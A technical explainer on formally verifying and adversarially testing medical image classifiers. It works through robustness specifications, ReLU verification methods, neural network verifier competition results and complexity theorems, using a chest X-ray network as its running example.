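# Formal verification and adversarial testing of medical AI: what can be guaranteed and what cannot

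## What it means to verify or to test a medical classifier

A medical classifier is a computer program that takes a measurement of a patient, such as an X-ray, a skin photograph or a heart trace, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications, additions and simple on-off units. A programmer designs the chain, but a training process sets the numbers inside it, called weights, by adjusting them until the outputs match a large set of labelled examples. Since no person chose the weights, a hospital can learn very little from the code about how the program will behave on the next patient.

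Testing a classifier means running it on chosen inputs and checking the answers. Verifying it, as Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) use the term in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, means reasoning mathematically about its behaviour to guarantee a formally stated property. Unlike a test, a proof covers every input in a set, including those nobody will ever run, but somebody has to define the set first, which is a large part of the difficulty in medicine. Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 46 studies of such methods and found that scaling to large networks and real-world validation remain open problems.

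### A chest X-ray network as a function

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. It is nearly a decade old, but it is a convenient running example because its input and output are simple. The 121-layer network takes a frontal X-ray, scaled to 224 × 224 pixels, and outputs a probability of pneumonia.

Mathematically, the classifier is a function f from n numbers to m numbers. The n inputs are pixel values and the m outputs are scores, one per label. With two labels, "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", the prediction, or top label, is the one with the higher score. CheXNet gives a single probability p, but 1 − p can serve as the second score, and a clinic can use a cut-off other than one half by adding a constant to one of the scores. The weights of f come from training on 98,637 X-rays, not from hand-written rules about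 lungs. Software labelled those X-rays by searching radiologists' written reports for disease names.

### Four claims that people run together

The claim that this network "works" could mean at least four things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

In the narrowest sense, verifying a classifier means showing that its code does what its author specified. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the tradition of such proofs to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small routine always stops and always produces the factorial of its input. Turing split the program into single instructions, proved a lemma about each, and joined the lemmas together. For a neural network, the equivalent claim is only that the software performs exactly the multiplications and additions that the weights define. Code review, software tests and program proofs can all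 help check this claim, but they can't show whether the weights are any good.

A stronger claim is that the network satisfies a stated property, for instance that changing each pixel of a particular X-ray by at most one grey level cannot change the network's output from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia". A mathematical proof can establish this claim, and a single altered X-ray on which the property fails refutes it.

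Most published results report accuracy on a sample. Rajpurkar and colleagues asked four Stanford radiologists to label 420 test images and compared readers by F1 score, a number between 0 and 1 that combines how many of a reader's positive calls are right with how many of the true cases the reader finds. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. The 95% interval for the difference, 0.005 to 0.084, barely excludes zero, and one of the four radiologists scored higher than the network, at 0.442. Each comparison treated another radiologist's label as the truth, so the score measures agreement among readers more than it measures who had pneumonia. The radiologists and the network saw only the frontal view and no patient history, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a view from the side. These results are useful evidence about 420 images from one collection, but they do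 not bound the network's errors on images outside the sample or show how it responds to small alterations of the images inside it.

The last claim, that patients fare better, needs evidence comparing patients whose doctors have the tool with patients whose doctors do not. The CheXNet comparison did not track anyone's treatment. A network can agree with radiologists without changing a patient's care, if the doctor would have prescribed the same antibiotic anyway. It can also do harm at the same measured accuracy if doctors stop checking it. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) notes that people tend to overtrust automation. Formal proof applies to the first two kinds of claim, but regulators mostly weigh evidence for the last two.

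### From a wish to a specification

Nobody can prove that CheXNet reports pneumonia exactly when the patient has pneumonia. As Albarghouthi explains, such a proof needs a mathematical definition of the correct answer. Turing could prove his factorial routine correct because the factorial has such a definition. Recognition tasks have none, which is why people train networks to do them.

Narrower properties can still have exact statements. A specification has two parts: a condition on the input and a condition that the output must then meet. The input condition usually describes a perturbation set, written S(x), which contains all the altered versions of one input x that the claim is to cover. By far the most common choice in verification research is the L-infinity ball, in which every pixel may change independently by at most a fixed amount ε:

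S(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i }

Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and ε is 0.1. A pixel at 0.50 may then take any value from 0.40 to 0.60, and each pixel can change independently of its neighbours. The name "L-infinity ball" comes from the L-infinity norm, which measures the distance between two images by the largest difference at any single pixel. For an image of two pixels the ball is a square, and for three it is a cube. Researchers usually pick a much smaller ε than 0.1, often 1/255, which is one step on an 8-bit grey scale. The set includes every faint speckle pattern that changes no pixel by more than ε, but an X-ray of the same patient turned by two degrees will normally fall outside it.

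Local robustness is the property that the predicted label stays the same throughout this set:

for all x′ in S(x): top label of f(x′) = top label of f(x)

The margin, which is the score of the expected label minus the highest score of any other label, is often easier to work with. If an X-ray's expected label is pneumonia, and it scores 2.1 for pneumonia and 0.4 for no pneumonia, the margin is 1.7. The classifier is robust on that X-ray if no permitted alteration reduces the margin to zero or below.

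Definitions of robustness differ on whether the prediction must be correct. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define local robustness with the true label, so an X-ray that the network misreads cannot count as robust. But they define the "maximal safe radius", the largest ε for which the prediction does not change, with the network's own prediction. Under the predicted-label definition, which is the one given above, a network can be robust at an image it misclassifies. A program that answers "no pneumonia" to every image is locally robust at every image and for every ε, yet it misses every patient who has pneumonia. A robustness figure therefore means little without an accuracy figure.

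### Proved, violated, unknown

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to determine whether the network satisfies the specification. It can return three answers.

"Proved" means that the property holds for every input in the set. The resulting certificate covers only one network, one input and one perturbation set, so a retrained network or another patient's X-ray needs a new one. "Violated" comes with a counterexample, an input in the set for which the output condition fails. For local robustness, the counterexample is an adversarial example, an altered image that gets a different label. "Unknown" means that the verifier ran out of time or that its approximations were too coarse to decide, so the property may or may not hold.

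A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it settles every case given enough time. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Some definitions of soundness are stricter. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier to return only genuine counterexamples. A complete verifier may need more time than any hospital or manufacturer has.

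Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of an annual competition for verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A correct "proved" or "violated" earned 10 points, "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150 points. The winning tool reached a definite answer on 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This rate should not be applied to medical AI, because nearly a third of the problems concerned small text classifiers with only 30 inputs, 18 concerned a network that processes full-size colour photographs, and none of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe consists of medical images.

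### What size means

Inside an L-infinity ball, each input number can vary independently, so a proof has to cover as many dimensions as there are input numbers. The counts are calculated by simple multiplication.

| Input | Arithmetic | Input numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbnail X-ray | 28 × 28 | 784 |
| Thumbnail 3D scan | 28 × 28 × 28 | 21,952 |
| Grey image, 224 pixels a side | 224 × 224 | 50,176 |
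| Colour image, 224 pixels a side | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| 3D scan, 512 voxels a side | 512 × 512 × 512 | 134,217,728 |

The thumbnails are real research data. For *MedMNIST v2*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) shrank 5,856 chest X-rays of children, some of them more than 2,700 pixels on a side, to 28 × 28. They did this so that experiments would need little computation, but it removed most of what a radiologist would look at. The two-dimensional sets also exist at 64, 128 and 224 pixels a side, according to the dataset description in *Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data* (2025), so researchers can study the same task at increasing image sizes. The number of input values rises 192-fold from the thumbnail X-ray to the colour image at 224 pixels a side, and almost 900-fold again from there to the scan at 512 voxels a side.

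The number of input values that can vary independently depends on the specification. CheXNet's training started from the weights of a network trained on colour photographs, so it takes three numbers per pixel, and a grey X-ray is normally entered as three identical copies. A specification that keeps the copies identical has 50,176 free values, while one that lets them differ has 150,528, and most of the images it covers are tinted pictures that no X-ray machine produces. A specification that allows only a uniform change in brightness has one free value at any image size.

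### Finding a fault and proving that there is none

Local robustness is a claim about every image in a set, so a single bad image disproves it. Harmless examples prove it only if they include every image in the set.

Checking every image in the set is infeasible even for the thumbnail. If each of its 784 pixels can go one grey level down, stay the same, or go one level up, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ versions of the image, a number with 375 digits. An attack instead searches for a counterexample, typically by following the network's gradient to find the direction in which small pixel changes lower the margin fastest. Finding a counterexample proves the fault, but a failed search does not show whether none exists or the search missed it.

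Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed in *SoundnessBench* that strong attacks can fail to find faults in a network that is not robust. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify ten chosen inputs each while resisting attack everywhere else. They then attacked the networks using 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and also using AutoAttack, a standard bundle of several attack methods. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted faults. Each network took between 10 and 75 input values, far fewer than any medical image contains. In the two networks where they measured it, the planted inputs lay extremely close to the boundary between labels, which helps to explain why the attacks missed them. Because the faults were planted deliberately, the experiment does not estimate how often ordinary training leaves hidden faults.

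A computer proof can be wrong if the program that produced it contains an error. Zhou and colleagues ran well-known verifiers on the same networks, and three of the verifiers reported proofs of properties that were false. In two cases the cause was a shared software library that made a wrong assumption about one type of layer, which its developers have since corrected. A proof may also fail to hold for the network in use, because many verifiers use exact real numbers in their calculations while the network computes with rounded ones, and the rounding can change its answer very near a label boundary.

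A counterexample requires much less trust than a claim of "proved", because anyone who has the network can run it on that one image and look at the label. The competition organisers check every submitted counterexample this way. They have no comparable check for "proved" claims, and they name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

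## How a verifier proves a property of a neural network

A verifier cannot run a network on every image in a perturbation set, so it relies on each step of the network being simple. The multiplications and additions are linear, and the smallest value of a linear function over a box of inputs is easy to find by setting each input to whichever end of its range makes the sum smaller.

The difficulty comes from the on-off units between the linear steps. The most common kind is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive number unchanged (on) and replaces a negative number with zero (off), so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If a verifier could determine whether each ReLU was on or off, the whole network would reduce to one linear function. The methods below differ mainly in how they treat the ReLUs that could be either.

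### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, which could be two pixels. The input to be certified is (0.6, 0.4) and ε is 0.2, so x1 can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 and x2 anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The network computes

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
m = h1 − h2 − 0.1

where m is the margin, and the label holds while m is positive. At the centre h1 is 1.0 and h2 is 0.2, so m is 0.7.

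The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.6 and 1.4, so it is always positive and the first ReLU is always on. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.6, so the second ReLU is on for some inputs in the set and off for others. Verification researchers call such a unit unstable, and a verifier has to allow for both cases.

If the second ReLU is on, h2 equals x1 − x2 and the margin is 2·x2 − 0.1. Its minimum is 0.3, reached when x2 is 0.2. If the ReLU is off, h2 is zero and the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.1. This case only covers inputs where x1 is no larger than x2, so the smallest margin is 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7. The minimum over the whole set is therefore 0.3, which proves the property.

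The same algebra gives the ε at which the property first fails. The smallest x2 in the set is 0.4 − ε, so the smallest margin is 0.7 − 2ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.35. At ε = 0.4 the set contains a counterexample, the point (0.6, 0), where h1 and h2 are both 0.6 and the margin is −0.1.

Each unstable ReLU gives two cases, so k of them can give up to 2ᵏ. Practical verifiers are therefore designed mainly to avoid checking every case.

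### Searching the cases with a solver

Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex in 2017 and later developed its successor, Marabou. Both use a constraint solver to search for a counterexample, which is an input in the set whose margin is zero or below. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds.

Reluplex first leaves out the link between each ReLU's input and output. It solves the remaining linear conditions with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. On the small network, it might return x1 = 0.4, x2 = 0.2 and h2 = 0.6, which gives a margin of −0.1. These values satisfy all the linear conditions, but the network can't produce them because the true h2 at that input is 0.2. The solver then tries to fix the mismatch. Lowering h2 to 0.2 raises the margin to 0.3, which removes the violation. Raising x1 to 0.8 makes h2 =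 0.6 correct, but it also raises h1 to 1.0, so the margin is again 0.3.

When repairs keep failing, the solver splits on the ReLU and checks its on and off cases separately. If the ReLU is on, a violation requires x2 to be at most 0.05, but x2 is at least 0.2 in the set. If it is off, a violation requires x1 + x2 to be at most 0.1, but the sum is at least 0.6. Both cases are contradictory, so no counterexample exists. Reluplex saves time by delaying these splits, because the linear conditions often produce a contradiction before it has to split on most of the ReLUs.

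A newer tool, NeuralSAT, adds conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of on and off choices leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records the choices responsible and skips every later case that contains them. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) compared NeuralSAT with other tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

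Case splitting with a solver is sound and complete for ReLU networks, since the number of cases is finite, but it used to be very slow. One of the competition's problem sets, from the original Reluplex work, consists of 45 networks that generate collision-avoidance advice for aircraft, each with 300 units and only five inputs. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems in that set with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

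Mixed-integer programming is another exact method. It treats verification as an optimisation problem, "make m as small as possible", in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable a, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For the small network the conditions are

h2 ≥ 0
h2 ≥ x1 − x2
h2 ≤ 0.6a
h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 0.2(1 − a)

Setting a to 1 forces h2 to equal x1 − x2, and setting it to 0 forces h2 to be zero, so the four conditions describe the ReLU exactly. A general-purpose solver such as Gurobi can then minimise m and will return 0.3. The constants 0.6 and 0.2 come from the range of x1 − x2. If the preliminary bounds on a unit are loose, the solver has more false possibilities to rule out and takes longer.

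Mixed-integer programming is also sound and complete, but only if the solver is. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) prove that their verifier, *FOCUSBRANCH*, which passes its hardest remaining subproblems to such a solver, is sound if the solver is sound and proves every true property if the solver is also complete. Mixed-integer programming gets slow as the number of unstable units grows. The developers of α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition, use it only on their smaller networks.

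### Bounding the margin without splitting

A verifier can prove the property by finding a positive lower bound on the margin, without computing the exact minimum.

The way to bound m with the least computation is to carry intervals through the network. On the small network, h1 is at least 0.6 and h2 is at most 0.6, so m is at least 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.1 = −0.1. This bound is negative, so it doesn't prove the property, even though the property is true. The bound is too low because interval arithmetic combines the lowest value of h1, which occurs only at the input (0.4, 0.2), with the highest value of h2, which occurs only at (0.8, 0.2). The method takes little more computation than running the network twice, but the intervals become looser from layer to layer, and for a deep network with ordinary training the final interval is usually too wide to be useful. Some developers therefore train their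 networks to keep the intervals narrow.

CROWN and DeepPoly, two methods from 2018 and 2019, carry linear functions of the inputs through the network instead of plain numbers. A ReLU that is always on or always off needs no approximation. For an unstable one, the verifier draws a straight line above the bent graph of the ReLU. In the example the line goes from the point (−0.2, 0) to the point (0.6, 0.6), which gives

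h2 ≤ 0.75(x1 − x2) + 0.15

Putting this into the margin gives

m ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.75(x1 − x2) − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 − 0.25

The right-hand side is smallest at (0.4, 0.2), where it equals 0.2. Since this is positive, the linear bound proves the property without splitting into cases. The upper line and the two lower limits, h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ x1 − x2, enclose the ReLU in a triangle, an approximation called the triangle relaxation. The mixed-integer conditions above give the same triangle if a can take any value between 0 and 1.

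In a deeper network, the line above each ReLU depends on the range of that ReLU's input, so the verifier has to bound the early layers before the later ones. As Deng and colleagues describe, for each layer it substitutes the linear bounds backwards until only the input pixels remain, then sets the pixels to their worst permitted values. This takes far more computation than interval arithmetic because every layer needs its own backward pass, but graphics processors do it quickly.

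The verifier can choose some of the lines. When a unit raises the margin, the verifier needs a line below the ReLU, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. In the small example, h2 only lowers the margin, so there is no slope to adjust.

Interval bounds and linear bounds are both sound, and neither is complete. The example shows how much each gives away as ε grows.

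| Method | Lower bound on m | Value at ε = 0.2 | Proves the property for ε below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.7 − 4ε | −0.1 | 0.175 |
| Linear bounds (ε of 0.1 or more) | 0.8 − 3ε | 0.2 | 0.267 |
| Exact minimum | 0.7 − 2ε | 0.3 | 0.35 |

For any ε between 0.267 and 0.35, the property is true and linear bounds alone return "unknown".

Rounding inside the verifier can still make a bound slightly too high. PyRAT's developers say that their tool, a French verifier, allows for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor.

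### Joining bounds to splitting

Branch and bound combines the two ideas by trying a quick bound first and splitting only when that bound fails to prove the property. On the small network with ε = 0.3, the linear lower bound on the margin is −0.1, so the verifier splits on the second ReLU. If the unit is on, the margin is 2·x2 − 0.1, which is at least 0.1 because x2 is at least 0.1. If it is off, the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.1, which is at least 0.3 even if the verifier ignores the condition that x1 cannot exceed x2. Both bounds are positive, so the property is proved for ε = 0.3.

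Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the general procedure in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*. The verifier keeps a queue of subproblems, starting with only the original problem. It takes one from the queue and computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, that subproblem is finished. Otherwise, the verifier picks a ReLU whose state is not yet fixed and adds two subproblems to the queue, one with the unit on and one with it off. The property holds if the queue becomes empty.

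The procedure must end, because every split fixes one more ReLU and the network has a finite number of them. Once all of them are fixed, the network is linear, and a margin that still reaches zero is a real violation, provided the verifier enforces the conditions that the splits impose, such as x1 being no larger than x2. Branch and bound is then complete as well as sound, though it may reach its time limit long before the queue is empty.

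The search can require far fewer subproblems than plain enumeration. For five small networks trained on handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, Ren and colleagues report search trees of between 163 and 2,535 subproblems. Because bounds usually improve with each split along a branch, they sped up the search by having the verifier fix several ReLUs at once and only later work out how many it needed. This cut the average running time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems. However, a verifier that readjusts its slopes after a split may end up with a worse bound. In one of the five networks, the bound never worsened in only 72.3% of the branches.

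α,β-CROWN takes its name from its two main ingredients. The α part is the slope adjustment described above, and the β part works the on-off conditions from earlier splits into the bounds. The tool also adds cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of unit states. Most of this runs on a graphics processor.

Instead of splitting on ReLUs, a verifier can split the input box into smaller boxes, on which the bounds are tighter. This is practical for an aircraft network with five inputs, but not for an image with several thousand pixels. PyRAT therefore splits the input for small problems and splits on ReLUs for larger networks. *FOCUSBRANCH* covers attacks that change a few pixels by any amount, and it splits on which pixels are changed. There are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels from a 28 × 28 image. Deng and colleagues report that,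 on fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole layer before it, *FOCUSBRANCH* verified 87.2% of the candidate problems, taking 75 seconds on average. The best earlier tool verified 42.5%.

### Following the whole set of outputs

Other methods compute a reachable set, which contains every output the network can produce from the perturbation set. The verifier then checks whether any output in this set breaks the rule.

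NNV and nnenum, two of the tools in the competition, represent such sets as star sets. A star set consists of an anchor point, a list of directions called generators, and linear constraints on how far one may move along each generator. The input box in the example has its anchor at (0.6, 0.4) and the generators (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2). Every point in the box is the anchor plus c1 times the first generator plus c2 times the second, where c1 and c2 lie between −1 and 1.

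A linear layer turns one star into another. The verifier applies the layer to the anchor and the generators and leaves the constraints unchanged. The values entering the two ReLUs therefore form a star with anchor (1.0, 0.2) and generators (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2).

The second ReLU is unstable, so an exact analysis splits the star in two. The "on" star gains the constraint 0.2 + 0.2·c1 − 0.2·c2 ≥ 0, and its margin is 0.7 + 0.4·c2, with a minimum of 0.3. The "off" star gains the opposite constraint, its second value becomes zero, and its minimum margin is 0.7. Both minimums match the hand calculation. A version that needs less computation keeps a single star, introduces a new coefficient for h2 and constrains it with the triangle. Its minimum margin is 0.2, the same as with linear bounds.

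The exact version is sound and complete for ReLU networks, but the number of stars can double with each unstable unit, and finding the range of a value inside a star usually requires solving a linear program. The single-star version is sound but incomplete. The tools CORA and PyRAT rely mainly on zonotopes, which are stars whose coefficients range from −1 to 1 with no further constraints. Zonotopes are faster to work with but less precise.

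An exact analysis takes more work, but it can describe every counterexample, whereas other methods give one. In the small network with ε = 0.4, the property fails exactly when x2 is 0.05 or less, whatever the value of x1. A developer learns much more about the fault from this condition than from the single point (0.6, 0). NNV can also handle segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image.

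### How the tools performed in competition

VNN-COMP has compared these tools every year since 2020. The 2025 round had 16 benchmarks, or sets of related problems, in its regular track and nine in an extended track. The points for right and wrong answers were the same as in 2026, so one wrong answer cancelled fifteen correct ones. All the tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost. Whoever proposed a benchmark set its time limits, which could total at most six hours.

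The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others received a proportionate share, so a benchmark with 12 problems counted as much as one with 1,080. Eight teams submitted tools, one withdrew, and the remaining seven finished the regular track as follows.

| Place | Tool | Main method | Score out of 1,600 | Wrong answers, official count | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
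| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | Constraint solving with bounds | 1,430.2 | 5 | 17 |
| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | CORA | Zonotopes with splitting | 987.2 | 2 | 20 |
| 5 | NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 0 | 19 |
| 6 | nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | SobolBox | Sampling and optimisation | 593.3 | 55 | 437 |

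"Wrong" in this table includes claims of a violation without a valid counterexample. The organisers published two counts because rounding could make the same counterexample violate a property on one machine and narrowly satisfy it on another. The official ranking accepted only counterexamples that violated the property on the organisers' machine with no tolerance, and a second analysis allowed a discrepancy of one millionth.

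The tolerant count is the better guide to soundness because the official count included some false proofs. In one benchmark, every problem had a planted fault like those of Zhou and colleagues, so any proof had to be false. NeuralSAT still officially received credit for 12 proofs there, and CORA for 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its developers had contributed the benchmark. On CIFAR-100, a set of thumbnail photographs, NNV officially took first place with 190 proofs out of 200 problems, but 19 of its answers were wrong under the tolerant count. This may be because NNV includes a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

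SobolBox has a more basic weakness because it treats a failed search as a proof. It samples inputs, searches near them for the most extreme outputs, and reports a proof if none of the outputs it finds breaks the rule. Its developer describes these proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". Under the tolerant count, 403 of its 437 wrong answers came from text classifiers with 30 inputs and one hidden layer. Such errors on small networks make the method hard to justify for a network that reads X-rays, which has far more inputs.

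The organisers changed the rule again for 2026. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample must now satisfy the input condition exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but nobody can use that counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

### Results on the largest image networks

α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of about 2,700 problems in the 2025 regular track, but most of those involved small networks. The following results are closer to the scale of medical imaging, though none of the images is medical. "Solved" covers both proofs and counterexamples.

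| Benchmark | Input values | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins Aerospace | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 6 of 6 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG16, full-size photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 17 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet, small photographs | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 | 137 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100, thumbnails | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 | 100 | 29 |
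| Vision transformers, thumbnails | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 | 125 | 0 |

The results in the VGG16 row are considerably weaker than a proof of robustness for a network of clinical size. The problems range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528, and when only one pixel can vary, the set of possible inputs is tiny however large the image is. On the benchmark with the largest inputs, the tool found only counterexamples, and a successful attack is enough to find one.

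The success rates in the lower rows partly reflect how the proposers chose the problems. They removed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems that plain CROWN could already prove, so the remaining ones are harder than average. For the vision transformers, they also removed the problems where an attack succeeded, which is why there are no counterexamples. Each of these problems had a 100-second limit, and a manufacturer with one network to certify could wait much longer.

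The vision transformers were the hardest of the five sets for α,β-CROWN, even though they are by far the smallest networks. Besides using ReLUs, transformers multiply computed values together and use smooth functions, both of which are harder than ReLUs to enclose between straight lines. The proposers had already cut the networks down to two or three layers, and the networks labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

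A proof also requires the property to be true, and often it isn't. Another benchmark used image classifiers with seven layers of 250 units each, some trained normally and some trained in ways meant to make them robust. α,β-CROWN solved 153 of its 180 problems, 131 of them by finding a counterexample, which shows that the property is false.

### Choosing a verifier

In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools were converging on linear bounds with branch and bound, running on graphics processors. The July 2026 results fit that description. Of thirteen tools, α,β-CROWN again came first, followed by vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck, a new entry, combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

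An entry called SuperSimple gives some idea of what an ordinary user could achieve without specialist tuning. It runs an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither yields a proof, without ever splitting the problem into subproblems. It finished ninth, ahead of four other tools.

The tool that wins the competition is not necessarily the best choice for every network. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a study from Leiden University, compared verifiers by how many problems they solved, how long they took, and how much each added to a collection of others. A tool that solves fewer problems overall can still be valuable if it solves some that the others cannot. In the study, the leading verifiers complemented each other and none was consistently best. Similarly, in the 2022 competition, the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other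 did not.

That finding may have weakened since. Under the tolerant count of 2025, α,β-CROWN had the top score on all 16 regular benchmarks, sometimes jointly with other tools. However, its developers proposed several of those benchmarks, and every team could choose its settings for the competition. A hospital or manufacturer with a new network would have to choose its own settings. Even if it is no faster, a second verifier can expose a wrong proof by producing a counterexample that checks out.

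## Why proof gets harder as networks and images grow

Some of the difficulty in verifying large networks comes from slow software and will shrink as the tools improve. The rest follows from theorems about computation, geometry and the data. These theorems apply only where their assumptions hold, and several of the assumptions below fit medical images poorly.

### Every logic puzzle can be written as a verification problem

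Splitting 20 unstable ReLUs can produce 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases, which would take about 17 minutes to check at a millisecond each. At the same speed, checking all 2⁶⁰ possible cases for 60 unstable ReLUs would take more than 36 million years.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) classed the search for a violation as NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but a fast general method for finding solutions would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of them. Most computer scientists therefore believe no such method exists.

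The usual way to prove this kind of result is to translate a known hard puzzle into the new problem. In the puzzle called 3SAT, one looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, turn any such puzzle into a network with a single hidden layer. Each variable becomes an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and the output is

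y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ max(0, 1 − tⱼ)

where tⱼ adds up the three terms of clause j, counting x for a plain variable and 1 − x for a negated one. Two ReLUs compute each |xᵢ − ½| and one more handles each clause.

With three variables and the single clause above, the inputs A = 0, B = 0, C = 1 break the clause, and y is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Changing A to 1 satisfies the clause and raises y to 1.5. With n variables, y reaches its upper limit of n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether y stays below n/2 could therefore solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly.

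Sälzer and Lange wrote their proof after finding gaps in the original by Katz and colleagues, which used the violating input itself as the solution to check without showing that it has few enough digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of the ReLUs' on-off states. Once that list is fixed, only a linear program remains, and computers solve those fast. Verification therefore takes polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size) if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Few other restrictions help. The problem stays hard with one hidden layer, or with only three distinct values for all the weights and offsets. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends the result to networks that use only ReLUs.

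Proving that no violation exists is the complement of finding one, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) classes it as coNP-complete. A counterexample is short evidence that a property is false, but nobody knows a kind of short evidence that exists for every true property. This helps explain why competition organisers can check every counterexample but have no comparable check for proofs.

### What the number of inputs adds

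For a network with d inputs and n units in each of h hidden layers, the units' on-off states divide the input space into at most about nʰᵈ regions, and the network is linear on each. A verifier could check every region. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that no method can do fundamentally better than this on every network, assuming that 3SAT takes exponential time. For one hidden layer of 100 units and five inputs, the formula gives an upper limit of 10¹⁰ regions. Once the inputs outnumber the units, the number of on-off combinations is a tighter limit. With the 784 inputs of a thumbnail X-ray, the same 100 units could produce all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations (about 10³⁰).

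Verification can be intractable for deep networks even when the specification has few free values. A specification that varies only the brightness of the image, for example, avoids the steep rise in computation as d grows. But Froese and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-hard for networks with a single input if the number of layers can grow.

### Why the worst case does not settle the typical case

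These theorems guarantee that every complete verifier will be slow on some networks, but they give no reason to think that a trained pneumonia network is one of them. The 300 ReLUs in each of the aircraft networks allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of states, yet the best tools of 2025 solved every competition problem on those networks within about two minutes. A small ε also reduces the number of cases to check, because many units then never change state.

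*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026), a single-author technical report, argues that some networks remain hard to verify even when small random noise is added to their weights, so the difficulty doesn't depend on weights that line up exactly. The simplex method, by contrast, is slow on contrived problems but fast once a little random noise is added to the numbers. The report builds its hard networks from a variant of 3SAT in which either all the clauses can hold or at least a tenth of them must fail. The gap between these two outcomes grows with the size of the 3SAT problem, and so does the total effect of the noise. If the noise on each weight is small enough (a standard deviation of 1/2048), the gap remains larger than the noise's total effect, and verification stays hard.

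So the hard cases stay hard when noise is added. But Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify, and it seems that only experiments can show how hard a given kind of network is. The running times on medical scans, reported in a later section, are therefore better evidence for medicine than any of these theorems.

### Why fast bounds stay loose

Even a lower bound on the margin is hard to compute if it must be close to the true value. Froese and colleagues prove that estimating a network's largest output to within any constant factor is NP-hard, so a fast bounding method must be far off on some networks.

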